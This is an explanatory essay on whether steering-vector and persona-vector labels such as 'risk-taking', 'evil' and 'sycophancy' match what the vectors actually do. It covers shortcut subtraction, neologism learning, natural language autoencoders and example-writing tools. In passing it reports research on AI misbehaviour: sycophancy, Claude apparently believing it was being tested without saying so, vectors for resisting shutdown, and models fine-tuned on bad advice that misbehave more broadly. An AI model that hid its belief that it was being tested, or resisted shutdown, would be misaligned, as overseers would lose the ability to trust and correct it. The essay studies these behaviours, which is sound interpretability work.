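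If we take the results at face value, a label taken from a description accurately reflects how the steered model describes itself, as we would expect if the vector carried the *concept* of a risk-taker without the disposition. The researchers could also separate the two deliberately, by combining a direction that changed play with the reverse of one that changed questionnaire answers. In 69–89% of attempts, depending on the model, reported and actual risk then moved in opposite directions, so checking the label by asking the model about itself would have given the wrong answer.

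Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that self-reports could predict behavior when the questions concerned the specific behavior or when the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation. In separate conversations, the agreement between self-reports and behavior often disappeared.

### Overlap between descriptions and questionnaires

Even the questionnaire results may partly reflect shared wording. A direction built from "outgoing, energetic, sociable" may raise scores on "is outgoing, sociable" because the two texts nearly match. Kocielnik and colleagues measured how similar each extraction text was to each questionnaire item. The closest match between a Big Five profile and the Big Five inventory scored 0.717, almost the same as the 0.718 for a control built from the inventory's own items. They accept that shared wording is a serious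 objection for this direction.

The overlap was smaller for the risk descriptions. The researchers built a control direction for agreeing with DOSPERT's own items, and it had a cosine of at most 0.036 with one of the risk-description directions, so that risk direction can't just represent agreement with those items. They also checked whether the shared phrasing "someone who ..." linked the descriptions to the Big Five inventory. When they removed it from the extraction texts, the effects on both questionnaires changed together, although only one questionnaire uses the phrase.

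More seriously, directions unrelated to personality could also change the personality scores. Directions for producing a large quantity moved the Big Five risk score by 0.11 to 0.29, compared with 0.15 to 0.44 for the risk and personality directions. A researcher who used only this questionnaire could mistake a "large number" direction for a personality trait.

The persona-vector variant shows a different mismatch. The vector raised conscientiousness, even though the bold characters in its source text sounded disorganized and the cautious ones sounded careful. It also raised the other four traits, with openness rising the most. "Risk-seeking" describes the text used to make this vector better than it describes the vector's effect.

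### Subtracting the shortcuts

Task instructions seemed to be the exception, because they changed results on both games and questionnaires. But an instruction to flip as many cards as possible mentions quantity as well as risk. To separate quantity from risk, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve shortcut directions in the same way as the others, by contrasting pairs of texts. One contrasts "always turn over many cards" with the same instruction for few cards. Another contrasts 12 cards from a deck with 12 boxes from a crate, which changes the nouns but keeps the number. Others cover bare numerals, rating formats and agreement with questionnaire items.

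The researchers had good reason to suspect quantity. In all four models, the direction found using a command to take maximum risks was closer to the many-cards direction than to the direction found using the other risk instruction. In one model, the cosines were 0.45 and 0.38. The many-cards direction also affected the card game more than the command direction did, with a swing of 2.9 compared with 1.9, although the text used to find it doesn't mention risk.

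To remove a shortcut direction $q$ of length 1 from a steering vector $v$, one subtracts the part of $v$ that lies along $q$:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot q)\,q$$

In the toy example, $v = (1, 2)$ and the melodrama direction is $q = (0, 1)$. The dot product is 2, so

$$v' = (1, 2) - 2\,(0, 1) = (1, 0)$$

Only malice is left. If there are several shortcuts, one first replaces them with perpendicular vectors that span the same space, then subtracts the part along each vector.

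Steering with $v'$ can show how much of the rise in the evil score came from malice and how much from melodrama, which steering with $v$ could not. Suppose again that $v$ raised the score by 30 points. If malice caused all of the rise, $v'$ will also raise the score by 30, and if melodrama caused all of it, $v'$ will have no effect. If each contributed 10 points per unit, $v'$ will raise the score by 10, a third of the original effect.

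With all twelve shortcuts removed, task-instruction directions kept 32% of their effect on the games (95% interval, 18% to 47%), while own-choice directions kept 74%. The 32% is an average that gives more weight to precise measurements. Giving more weight to directions with large effects lowers it to 14%. By either calculation, the remaining effect never exceeded the control's at any dose. The task-instruction directions kept roughly 60% of their effect on the questionnaire, so without the shortcuts they behaved like directions found from descriptions.

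The loss was specific to quantity. Removing two quantity directions alone reduced the effect on the games to 43%, while removing the rating-format direction or the one for card-related nouns did not reduce it. In one case the removal shortened a task-instruction vector by only 5% but took away 59% of its effect, so the shorter length alone doesn't explain the loss. A 5% reduction in length means the vector had a cosine of about 0.31 with the part removed, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.31$, which suggests that removing even a modest overlap can greatly weaken the effect.

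The tests above edit only the steering vector. When the researchers instead removed the twelve directions from the model's activations throughout, the effect of steering on questionnaire answers collapsed, while removing twelve random directions left it intact. This result is harder to interpret because the removal also changed the unsteered answers. The model may need those directions to answer a rating question at all.

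### When a shortcut is part of the trait

The projection treats everything along the shortcut direction as contamination. But in the card game, turning over many cards *is* the risky policy. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that quantity cues may express part of what the instruction was meant to convey, so removing them could also remove some risk-taking.

The toy example has the same difficulty if nobody can find a pure melodrama direction. Suppose a researcher builds one from theatrical and plain stories, and the theatrical stories are also somewhat crueler. The shortcut direction might then be $(1, 3)$, which we scale to length 1 before subtracting:

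$$v' = (1, 2) - \frac{(1,2)\cdot(1,3)}{1^2 + 3^2}\,(1, 3) = (1, 2) - 0.7\,(1, 3) = (0.3, -0.1)$$

Removing the shortcut direction eliminates nearly all of the melodrama, but also 70% of the malice. A large drop after removal could therefore mean either that the label was wrong or that the shortcut direction contained some of the trait.

The controls could also miss shortcuts. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that missed shortcuts would inflate the remaining effect and so make their conclusion about task instructions too cautious. They are right about shortcuts, but an impure control causes an error in the opposite direction, and they have no way to measure which error is larger.

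A different game might show whether a direction represents risk or large quantities. Suppose the model had to say how many cards to leave face down, so that the smaller number was the riskier choice. A direction for large quantities would then make its play safer, while a direction for risk would still make it riskier. Researchers could run this test without first deciding how much of the quantity cue belongs to risk-taking.

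### What to call a direction taken from choices

Own-choice directions come closest to avoiding the trait word. Their extraction uses no description and no judge, so it has no naming or selection dependency, and a count of cards replaces the rubric. The category dependency remains because the researchers decided which games qualify as risk-taking.

I think "how safe the game looks" is also a strong candidate for the direction's label. The two halves of the contrast differ in the games themselves as well as in what the model does. A model that responds to the odds will turn over more cards when fewer of them are loss cards. The direction may therefore separate safe-looking games from dangerous ones, and adding it could make the model treat a game as safer than it is without making the model bolder.

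This would fit the result that counts most against the label "risk-taking". When own-choice directions built from one game were tested on the other, they had only 7% of the effect of a direction built from that other game. One direction from the balloon game moved the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03. Its counterpart from the card game moved the card score by 0.85 and the balloon score by 0.12. The balloon scores are less reliable because the models gave only about 4% of their probability to valid answers, but the 1.63 shift shows that steering can move them.

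Unlike the standard recipe, building a direction from each of two games and testing it on the other can show that one word covers two traits, as it apparently did here. The word may also cover more than one trait in people, since Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study in which behavioral measures of human risk-taking correlated only weakly.

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. The chosen gamble stayed and a new one replaced the other, so they could infer the model's preferences from which gambles stayed longest. They then found the direction in its activations that best predicted those preferences. A vector made from words related to risk and safety had little effect on the model's later choices, while the vector made from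 its preferences led it to take more or less risk as intended.

Zhu and colleagues report that their vectors also changed how risky the model rated real-world acts, such as cheating on an exam. But they chose the most effective layer separately for each test (layer 39 for gambles and layer 8 for ratings). Kocielnik and colleagues kept the layers the same across tests, which makes transfer harder to achieve and more informative. The name "risk" is also questionable here, because Zhu and colleagues fitted their direction to how strongly the model preferred each gamble, so "attractive gamble" describes the data at least as well.

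### Descriptions that do change choices

Descriptions may work unusually badly for risk-taking. Kocielnik and colleagues chose this trait partly because earlier studies had consistently failed to link models' self-reports about risk to their behavior. For altruism, a description does seem to affect choices. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a vector for Qwen2.5-7B from a description of altruism and 50 moral dilemmas, then had the model divide $100 with another player. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it.

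One possible reason is that the dilemmas included charitable giving, which resembles dividing money much more than a description of a thrill-seeker resembles a card game. Disturbing the model could also have caused part of the rise, because strong steering away from altruism increased its offers too. Random directions of the same length would be a useful comparison.

The forgiveness vector in the same study did worse. As its strength increased, a judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. When another player had betrayed its trust, the steered model talked about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of about $30. Sun and Zhang count this as less forgiving. But forgiving someone doesn't require trusting them with more money, so the game may be a poor measure of the trait. Either way, the judge's scores alone would not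 have shown that the model's answers and choices disagreed.

Measuring several behaviors at once can show more specifically how a label is wrong. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested a vector for each of five AI agent traits on measures of all five. The vector for "risk calibration" changed the measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and the measure of risk calibration by only 0.40. All five vectors mainly made the model act more and defer less, so the researchers concluded that the vectors shared one "agency" disposition. But the vectors weren't interchangeable, since 88% of the model's actions were web searches under the tool-use vector, while nearly half involved running code under the autonomy vector.

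## Whether the "evil" direction means evil to the model

The tests described so far compare a vector's effects with the researcher's idea of the trait. One experiment instead had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct describe an "evil" vector in its own words. The experimenters taught the model a new word using text it had generated while steered with the vector, then asked what the word meant. The answers mostly described existential dread.

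### Teaching a model a new word

The method, neologism learning, grew out of a worry similar to the category dependency. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models sort the world into different concepts, so a familiar label can lead researchers to assume that a model's concept matches the human one. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in an OpenAI network whose activity correlated with how positive a text was. Calling its concept "sentiment$_M$", with M for machine, would remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

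In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method in depth on a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. They added a token to the vocabulary and gave it an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input. This embedding started as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding. They then appended "Give me a ~word answer" to ordinary requests and paired each request with two responses, $y^+$, which shows the concept, and $y^-$, which doesn't. Training adjusted only the new embedding, to make $y^+$ more likely. In Mistral 7B, for example, this means training 4,096 numbers. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared this with a small fine-tuning add-on that has 3.4 million trainable numbers.

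To write down what the training minimizes, let $r(y)$ measure how much the trained embedding $e$ has raised the probability of response $y$ to request $x$:

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_e(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability before training. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(e) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y^+)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. The first term is small when the new word favors $y^+$ over $y^-$. The second is small when the word also makes $y^+$ more likely than it used to be.

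The rest of the model hasn't changed, so it still uses English as before, and researchers can ask it for synonyms or a description of the new word. The answers might be invented, so Hewitt and colleagues check them with a "plug-in evaluation", which replaces the new word with the description and measures whether the model behaves the same way. Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's ordinary responses and the training examples. Descriptions that a second model compiled from the first model's answers closed 83%, but the most common single synonym closed only 25%.

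Some synonyms worked even though they make no sense to a person. For a word that meant single-sentence answers, Gemma produced the synonym "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

### From evil prompts to dread

The experimenters built vectors for "evil", "sycophancy" and "hallucination" with the original persona-vector prompts. They took activations from layer 20 and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The "evil" vector passed the usual checks. Responses steered with it scored 92.89 for evil, and their activations projected strongly onto the vector even when the model reread them without steering.

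When the researchers asked the steered model about itself, its answers were somewhat incoherent, so they turned to neologism learning. They trained new words on both the original material, which the model had written under instructions to be evil, and text it had written under steering. They then asked about each word in many phrasings and had another model condense the answers into one instruction.

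The word trained on the prompted text read as evil, while the word trained on the steered text read as existential dread, with evil as a minor theme. The words trained on text steered with the sycophancy and hallucination vectors read as warmth and mysticism, respectively. When asked for synonyms of the sycophancy word, the model gave "crush", "smitten", "fascinated", "head-over-heels" and "heart-fluttering".

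The dread word was also very effective at producing what the vector measures. Its responses scored 80.21 for evil and lay more than two standard deviations further along the "evil" vector than the steered responses did. Neither the word trained on prompted text nor a second difference-in-means vector, which the experimenters built from steered text, showed this advantage. The second vector behaved much like the first but produced less coherent output.

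The obvious objection is that the prompted text is what the vector came from, and the word trained on that text did read as evil. Perhaps the vector is fine and steering introduces the dread. But averaging could produce a dread vector even from text that is plainly evil. Suppose each evil response shifts the activations by a tone $t$, which is always the same, plus malicious content $m_i$, which depends on the question. Over $n$ questions, the difference in means is

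$$v = t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

Stealing from a wallet and manipulating a colleague are different kinds of content. If the $m_i$ were perpendicular to each other, averaging would shrink them, as it does jacob g w's perpendicular steering vectors, while the tone would keep its full length. The vector would then be mostly tone, even though a reader would find malice in every response.

This is a guess, and the real effect would be weaker because malicious responses surely have more in common than their tone. The experimenters suspect that steered text contains subtle traces of how the vector and the model interact, but they have no formal explanation either.

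### The "dreadful but not evil" test

The experimenters could test dread as a rival label without using the new word or any steering. They prompted the ordinary model to be dreadful but not evil, projected its responses on the "evil" vector, and had the judge score them. They did the same for the other two traits.

| Vector | Prompt for the rival label | Trait score, steered text | Trait score, rival text |
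|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Dreadful but not evil | 92.89 | 18.71 |
| Sycophancy | Warm but not sycophantic | 89.13 | 55.37 |
| Hallucination | Mystical, without hallucinating | High | No large drop |

In each case, the vector separated the rival text from normal text about as clearly as it separated steered text from normal text. If the "evil" vector measured evil as the judge scores it, and normal text scores near zero, the dreadful responses should have projected only about a fifth as far. Most of their projection must therefore come from something other than judged evil.

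The results for the other traits are less damaging to the labels. The "warm but not sycophantic" text scored 55.37 for sycophancy, above the 50 at which the standard recipe counts a response as showing the trait, so it was still fairly sycophantic. The mystical responses tended to correct a user's false claim and then explore it as if it were true. In one, the model said that President Kennedy never met aliens, then invited the user to imagine that he had. The judge counted this as hallucination. That judgment is debatable, but the test doesn't show that the vector responds to text free of hallucination.

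### How much the projections prove

The dreadful text came from a single detailed prompt, while the evil text used to build the vector came from five plain ones. The experimenters acknowledge that this makes the comparison uneven, and it matters because a projection depends on how far a text has moved as well as in which direction. Suppose the vector has a cosine of 0.9 with an evil axis and 0.3 with a dread axis perpendicular to it. Text that moves one unit toward evil and text that moves three units toward dread then have the same projection:

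$$1 \times 0.9 = 3 \times 0.3$$

A detailed prompt could easily produce the larger movement. It could also make the responses more alike, which would raise Cohen's $d$, the measure the experimenters used to compare the texts. Comparing the cosines between the vector and each text's shift from normal text would help. In this example, the cosine is 0.9 for the evil text and 0.3 for the dreadful text.

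A fairer comparison used one detailed prompt on each side. Responses to "evil but not dreadful" projected strongly on the vector, only slightly less than responses to "dreadful but not evil". The experimenters take this as mild evidence that the vector represents dread more than evil. It seems at least as natural to conclude that the vector contains a good deal of both. If the two sets of responses had moved equally far along perpendicular axes, the vector would lie roughly halfway between those axes. The judge scored the responses only for evil, so we don't know how much dread remained in the "evil but not dreadful" responses.

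The experimenters summarize the vector as representing dread, which leads to evil when the model expresses it freely. The dread word's score of 80.21 fits this account, but it would also fit a word containing plenty of malice that the model's description played down. The test can't distinguish these explanations because its prompt explicitly forbids evil. Prompting the model to be dreadful, without mentioning evil, would be more informative. A score near 80 would support the experimenters' account, and a score near 19 would suggest that the model's description had left something out.

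### Whether a model describes its new words faithfully

There is good reason to doubt such descriptions. Park and colleagues trained a word for child-friendly answers, and Mistral 7B gave sensible synonyms for it, such as "childlike" and "uncomplicated". But when asked to describe the answers, it sometimes invented words, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily".

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) gives the strongest evidence of unfaithful description. Africa and Holmes wanted to tie a bad behavior to a token that users can't type, and trained one such token on reckless advice about extreme sports. Three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters learned to recognize and compare examples of the behavior almost perfectly. The researchers then asked each model 90 times for a single word that expressed the token's meaning.

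| Model | Most common answers | Relation to reckless advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | "imbalance" (24), "slight" (6), "risky" (4), "wrong" (4) | Partial |
| Gemma-4-31B | "understand" (30), "lied" (19), "succeed" (14) | None apparent |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | "entity" (20), "object" (16), "thing" (8) | None |

OLMo's answers probably come from the embedding's starting point, since it began as a copy of "thing" and stayed close to it. The same seems to have happened in the work of Hewitt and colleagues. Their word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". Their word for overusing "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". But a neutral starting word could hardly have produced the reading of existential dread, so that must come from the training text or from the way the experimenters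 asked.

The questioning could well have contributed, because the new word is in the prompt and so affects the answers in which the model describes it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", and that the model compiling the description had picked up on "like" appearing in the answers. A word that makes a model write gloomily would also produce gloomy answers to questions about its meaning, and a summarizer might well report dread. That report would describe the tone of the text accurately but would be little evidence of what the word means to the model.

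The training method may matter too. Africa and Holmes trained their tokens on direct questions, such as whether a given text contains the concept. In pilot runs on two smaller Qwen models, they also tried training only on requests of the form "Give me a ~word answer". In 11 of 12 cases, the resulting words failed basic tests of recognizing or comparing examples. A word can therefore be good at producing a behavior even if the model can't identify that behavior in text.

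*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) offers a stricter way to check descriptions. It trains a string of embeddings to stand in for a system prompt, then asks the model to put the embeddings into words. Sometimes the model answers only "You are a helpful assistant", so the researchers try many candidate descriptions as system prompts and keep those that best predict the training text. The same procedure could compare "dreadful", "evil" and "theatrical" as descriptions of the steered text.

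None of these doubts undermines the "dreadful but not evil" test. The experimenters used the new word only to choose which rival label to try, and the projections would be the same if they had thought of dread on their own. Doubts about faithfulness matter more for the claim that the direction means dread *to the model*. Trained verbalizers, which turn a direction into text, would at least avoid the intermediate steps of steered text and a new word.

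The result held across several random seeds and steering strengths, but it comes from one small model. Other models may organize the same traits differently. Of 19 general personality traits, Zeng and colleagues classed 16 as steerable in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b, where another 7 were already strong without steering. An "evil" vector from another model may therefore not be strongly associated with dread.

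### Warmth without sycophancy

The warmth reading has some support from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, in which Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors affect sycophancy. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post that summarizes their results, lists "loving", "happy" and "calm" among the vectors linked to sycophancy, and reports that suppressing such positive emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher. Some readers of the dread experiment concluded that "sycophancy" had always been a sinister name for something closer to people-pleasing.

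A reply can be warm without being sycophantic. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' examples, a user has stopped talking to most people and asks Claude to promise not to object. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active just before the reply, and the trained model then told the user plainly that it was concerned. A monitor based on a warmth vector might have flagged this reply as sycophantic. Calling the vector "warmth" would alert the monitor's users to that mistake, although the name might still be too broad, since sycophancy may itself consist of several separate behaviors.

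### Villains who talk like villains

Other readers blamed the text used to find the "evil" vector. They thought someone who talked like the evil training examples would seem dramatic rather than evil, because people who do real harm mostly talk like everyone else, perhaps with more self-righteousness. On this view, the prompts get the model to imitate a drama student playing a villain, and the vector captures that imitation.

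The wording of the recipe makes this plausible. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts persona vectors, defines evil partly through "evil entities" that enjoy human pain and oppose humanity in everything they do. This description fits a fantasy villain much better than a fraudster or a corrupt official.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the responses behind their "evil" vectors using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil. People may do harm as a means to an end, in revenge for a wounded ego, for the sake of an ideal, or for pleasure. Sadism became more common early in the model's training. Harm from ideals and wounded egos was rare, which the researchers think is partly due to their prompts. They used their Alex descriptions on a model without chat training, so the proportions may differ for Qwen.

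A model may also have trouble writing any villain other than a stock one. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), a study of how well models play villains, compares two models' versions of a scene between two manipulative characters. GLM-4.6 wrote a battle of wits with calculated smiles, while Claude Opus 4.1 had the characters snarl and shove. This supports the idea of a stock villain, but it doesn't explain why the model described dread rather than snarling.

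The style of the dreadful responses suggests an explanation. When the experimenters asked for advice on becoming powerful, one response described eternal shadow, a grim mirage and an uncaring cosmos. The writing is both ornate and gloomy, and we can't tell from the projection which quality the vector picked up. "Dread" is also an everyday word, so replacing "evil" with it could repeat the original mistake.

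The theatrical explanation also has to account for the word trained on the prompted text, which read as evil and not as theatrical. One answer is that the model learned "evil" largely from stories, so it uses the word partly for stage villains. The model and the researcher could then both use the word but mean different things by it. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind persona vectors, writes that such a vector lets researchers influence a behavior without explaining the model's full conception of evil.

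Researchers could test the theatrical explanation by changing the style of the text while keeping the malice. They could build one "evil" vector from harmful advice in plain, friendly language and another from the usual villain dialogue, then project the same dread-filled responses onto both. If the explanation is right, the responses should have much smaller projections on the plain-language vector. Researchers could also project cheerful but theatrical text, which should have little projection on a vector that tracks dread.

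## Describing a direction without being told its name

The "dread" reading depended on steered text and a newly trained word. Two tools from 2026 instead take the direction itself, as a list of numbers, and return text. They never receive the trait word, the prompts or the judge's rubric, so if one returns "malice" for a vector labeled "evil", it can't simply be repeating the label.

### From an activation to text and back

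*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has since used in safety audits of its models. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English.

An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation $h$ inserted where a token's embedding would normally go. It writes a description $z$. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It reads only $z$ and outputs its best guess at the activation, $R(z)$. Training reduces the squared distance between the guess and the original:

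$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The averages are taken over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each one. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a close reconstruction.

To judge the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this loss with $V$, the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

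$$V = \mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = \frac{V - \mathcal{L}}{V}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than that constant guess, and 1 if it is perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text leading up to each activation and first fine-tuned both parts on those summaries. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting far from the style it had learned.

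### What a good reconstruction shows

A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and reflects the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. Replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false but similarly worded one would barely change the reconstruction score. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness can pick out a suspect without knowing what he did.

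A misleading trait label can also get a low loss, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together. In the toy example, the "evil" vector is $(1, 2)$, which is mostly melodrama. Suppose the verbalizer labels it "pure evil", and the reconstructor has learned to read the verbalizer's "evil" as theatrical villainy. The reconstructor then returns $(1, 2)$, and the loss is zero. "Melodrama with some malice" would be a better description, but it couldn't lower the loss any further.

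Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time. This is good evidence against a private code, but not against the model using an ordinary word in a slightly unusual sense. If a model associates "evil" with stage villains, it probably associates "wicked" and "méchant" with them too.

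The FVE also covers the entire activation, much of which concerns topic, grammar and the next word. If malice accounts for 2% of the variance, leaving it out of the description lowers the FVE by only about 0.02. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 0.3 unexplained, equivalent to fifteen such omissions.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found signs of this in NLAs for Qwen3-8B. Over the first 100 training steps, the descriptions improved on every test. After that, they became less likely to reveal when a book was written or how the model had solved a math problem, even though reconstruction was still improving. One explanation they offer is that this information didn't help the reconstructor enough. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sensibly checks whether each claim is true of the activation, rather than relying on one reconstruction score for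 all of them.

Even when researchers corroborate a description by other means, a different description can still fit the evidence. NLA descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often believed it was being tested without saying so. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the test prompts more realistic, signs of this belief tended to become rarer, as they had predicted. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would have changed in the same way.

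### False claims in the descriptions

NLA descriptions can also contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model pick out the checkable claims in each description and compare them with the source text. False claims were common and did not become rarer with training, though most were related to the subject. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer cited a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

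Deleting a true claim from a description usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. Checking for repetition was more practical, because claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

Themes in these descriptions are more reliable than details, which is encouraging for trait labels because "evil" is a theme. But "dread" is also a theme, and a description that confuses the two would make the kind of error that matters here, a false claim that is close to the truth. A persona vector also has no neighboring tokens whose descriptions could be compared with its own. A researcher could instead build several vectors from different sets of questions and look for claims that recur in all their descriptions.

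Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a judge that rewarded true statements and penalized false ones during a short final stage of training. This also made the verbalizer worse at naming concepts they had injected into the model. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

### Reading a difference between activations

An NLA is trained on single activations, but a persona vector is the difference between two averages of activations. The subtraction removes whatever all activations share, so the vector is an unfamiliar kind of input for the NLA.

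Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used word analogies to test whether NLAs can describe activation differences. In the classic example, subtracting the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" should produce a vector whose description mentions "queen". Across four open models, the descriptions named the target word 80–87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. In analogies where the added word's own activation never led the verbalizer to the target, the combined vector still did so 77–82% of the time, so the target was not just an association with the added word. This is good evidence that an NLA can describe a difference, since the target word was not used to build the vector.

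The method did less well on behavior. The same researchers took three existing versions of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports, that had come to misbehave beyond those topics. They verbalized the difference between each version and the original, and an AI agent used the descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning had done. Its answers averaged 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only talk to the models and 3.55 for the best method they tried. The descriptions usually opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject only in passing. The agent treated the recurring labels as the main finding and mostly missed the misbehavior.

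Those labels may come from the summaries used to start the training. The prompt for the summaries asked Claude what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and suggested features to consider. These included register, genre, grammar and the flow of an argument, but not character or motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness". So if an NLA described an "evil" vector as "Gothic villain monologue", we should be cautious about concluding that the vector is about style. The description "wants to hurt people" would be more convincing, because it would go against the NLA's tendency to describe style.

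### Writing text that activates a direction

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, have a model write examples in place of descriptions. Their tool takes a direction $v$ and writes a text $x$ that should bring the original model's activations as close to $v$ as possible. The score is the highest cosine at any token:

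$$s(v, x) = \max_{t}\, \cos\big(v,\, h_t(x)\big)$$

Here $h_t(x)$ is the activation at token $t$ when the original model reads $x$ without steering. The tool is called a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. It is a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, trained first on eight million pairs of directions and texts, then with reinforcement learning on the score. Half of the directions were activations from web text, and half came from a sparse autoencoder, which finds directions without labels.

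No person or model had to write a label for any of this. Anyone can easily check the result by running the text through the original model and measuring the cosine. Unlike an NLA's score, a MAEM's score doesn't depend on a second trained network, which may represent "evil" differently from the original model.

In the toy example, the text that best matches the "evil" vector is a theatrical villain at $(1, 2)$, with a perfect score of 1. A good MAEM would therefore write villain speeches that mix malice and melodrama in the same proportions as the vector. But a reader would still have to name the direction from those speeches, and a reader who expects evil will find it in them.

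De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested whether a reader could identify steering vectors, a kind of direction the MAEM had not been trained on. They made 334 difference-in-means vectors for concepts such as plant viruses and calls to action, each from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without. They made another 119 vectors for behaviors such as narcissism and resisting shutdown by optimizing on pairs of statements, one that fits the behavior and one that doesn't. GPT-5.6 Sol then read eight texts for a vector and picked one of ten candidate descriptions.

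| What the judge read | Concepts identified | Behaviors identified |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from the MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Descriptions from an NLA | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Text from the model while steered | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Closest matches in 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Texts from the same model without MAEM training | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 10% | 10% |

The differences between the MAEM and the NLA could easily be due to chance. On behaviors, plain steered text did about as well as either, although the researchers had picked a steering strength at which it worked well. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses this simpler approach, giving a judge steered and unsteered responses and asking what concept explains the difference. A researcher who already runs the standard steering test could add this step with very little extra work by not telling the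 judge which trait to look for.

The scores support the labels less strongly than they appear to, because most of the alternatives were easy to tell apart from the right answer. For each behavior, the ten candidates were the behavior and its opposite, plus four others chosen at random with their opposites. The descriptions came from the same statements used to build the vectors, so the right answer summarized the vector's own training material, while most of the wrong ones were about something else. A judge can do well by recognizing that material, whether or not the label fits the vector better than a closely related one would.

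The judge identified narcissism from all eight sets of texts. But one of the MAEM's texts for narcissism, which the researchers picked by hand, includes the words "we present to you the greatest woman in the world". This text praises someone other than the speaker, and "showman's hype" would describe it better. Nobody offered the judge that label, and we can't tell from a single text whether the judge would have chosen it.

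Readers can also pick out the wrong shared feature of the texts. For the concept "structured lists", all 64 MAEM texts were lists, but the items were about politics, and the judge chose a candidate that matched the politics. The texts for a direction also tend to be alike, so a label based on them may be too narrow. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a model describe sparse autoencoder features from MAEM texts, the descriptions covered 38% of the other passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real passages.

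### Answering questions about an activation

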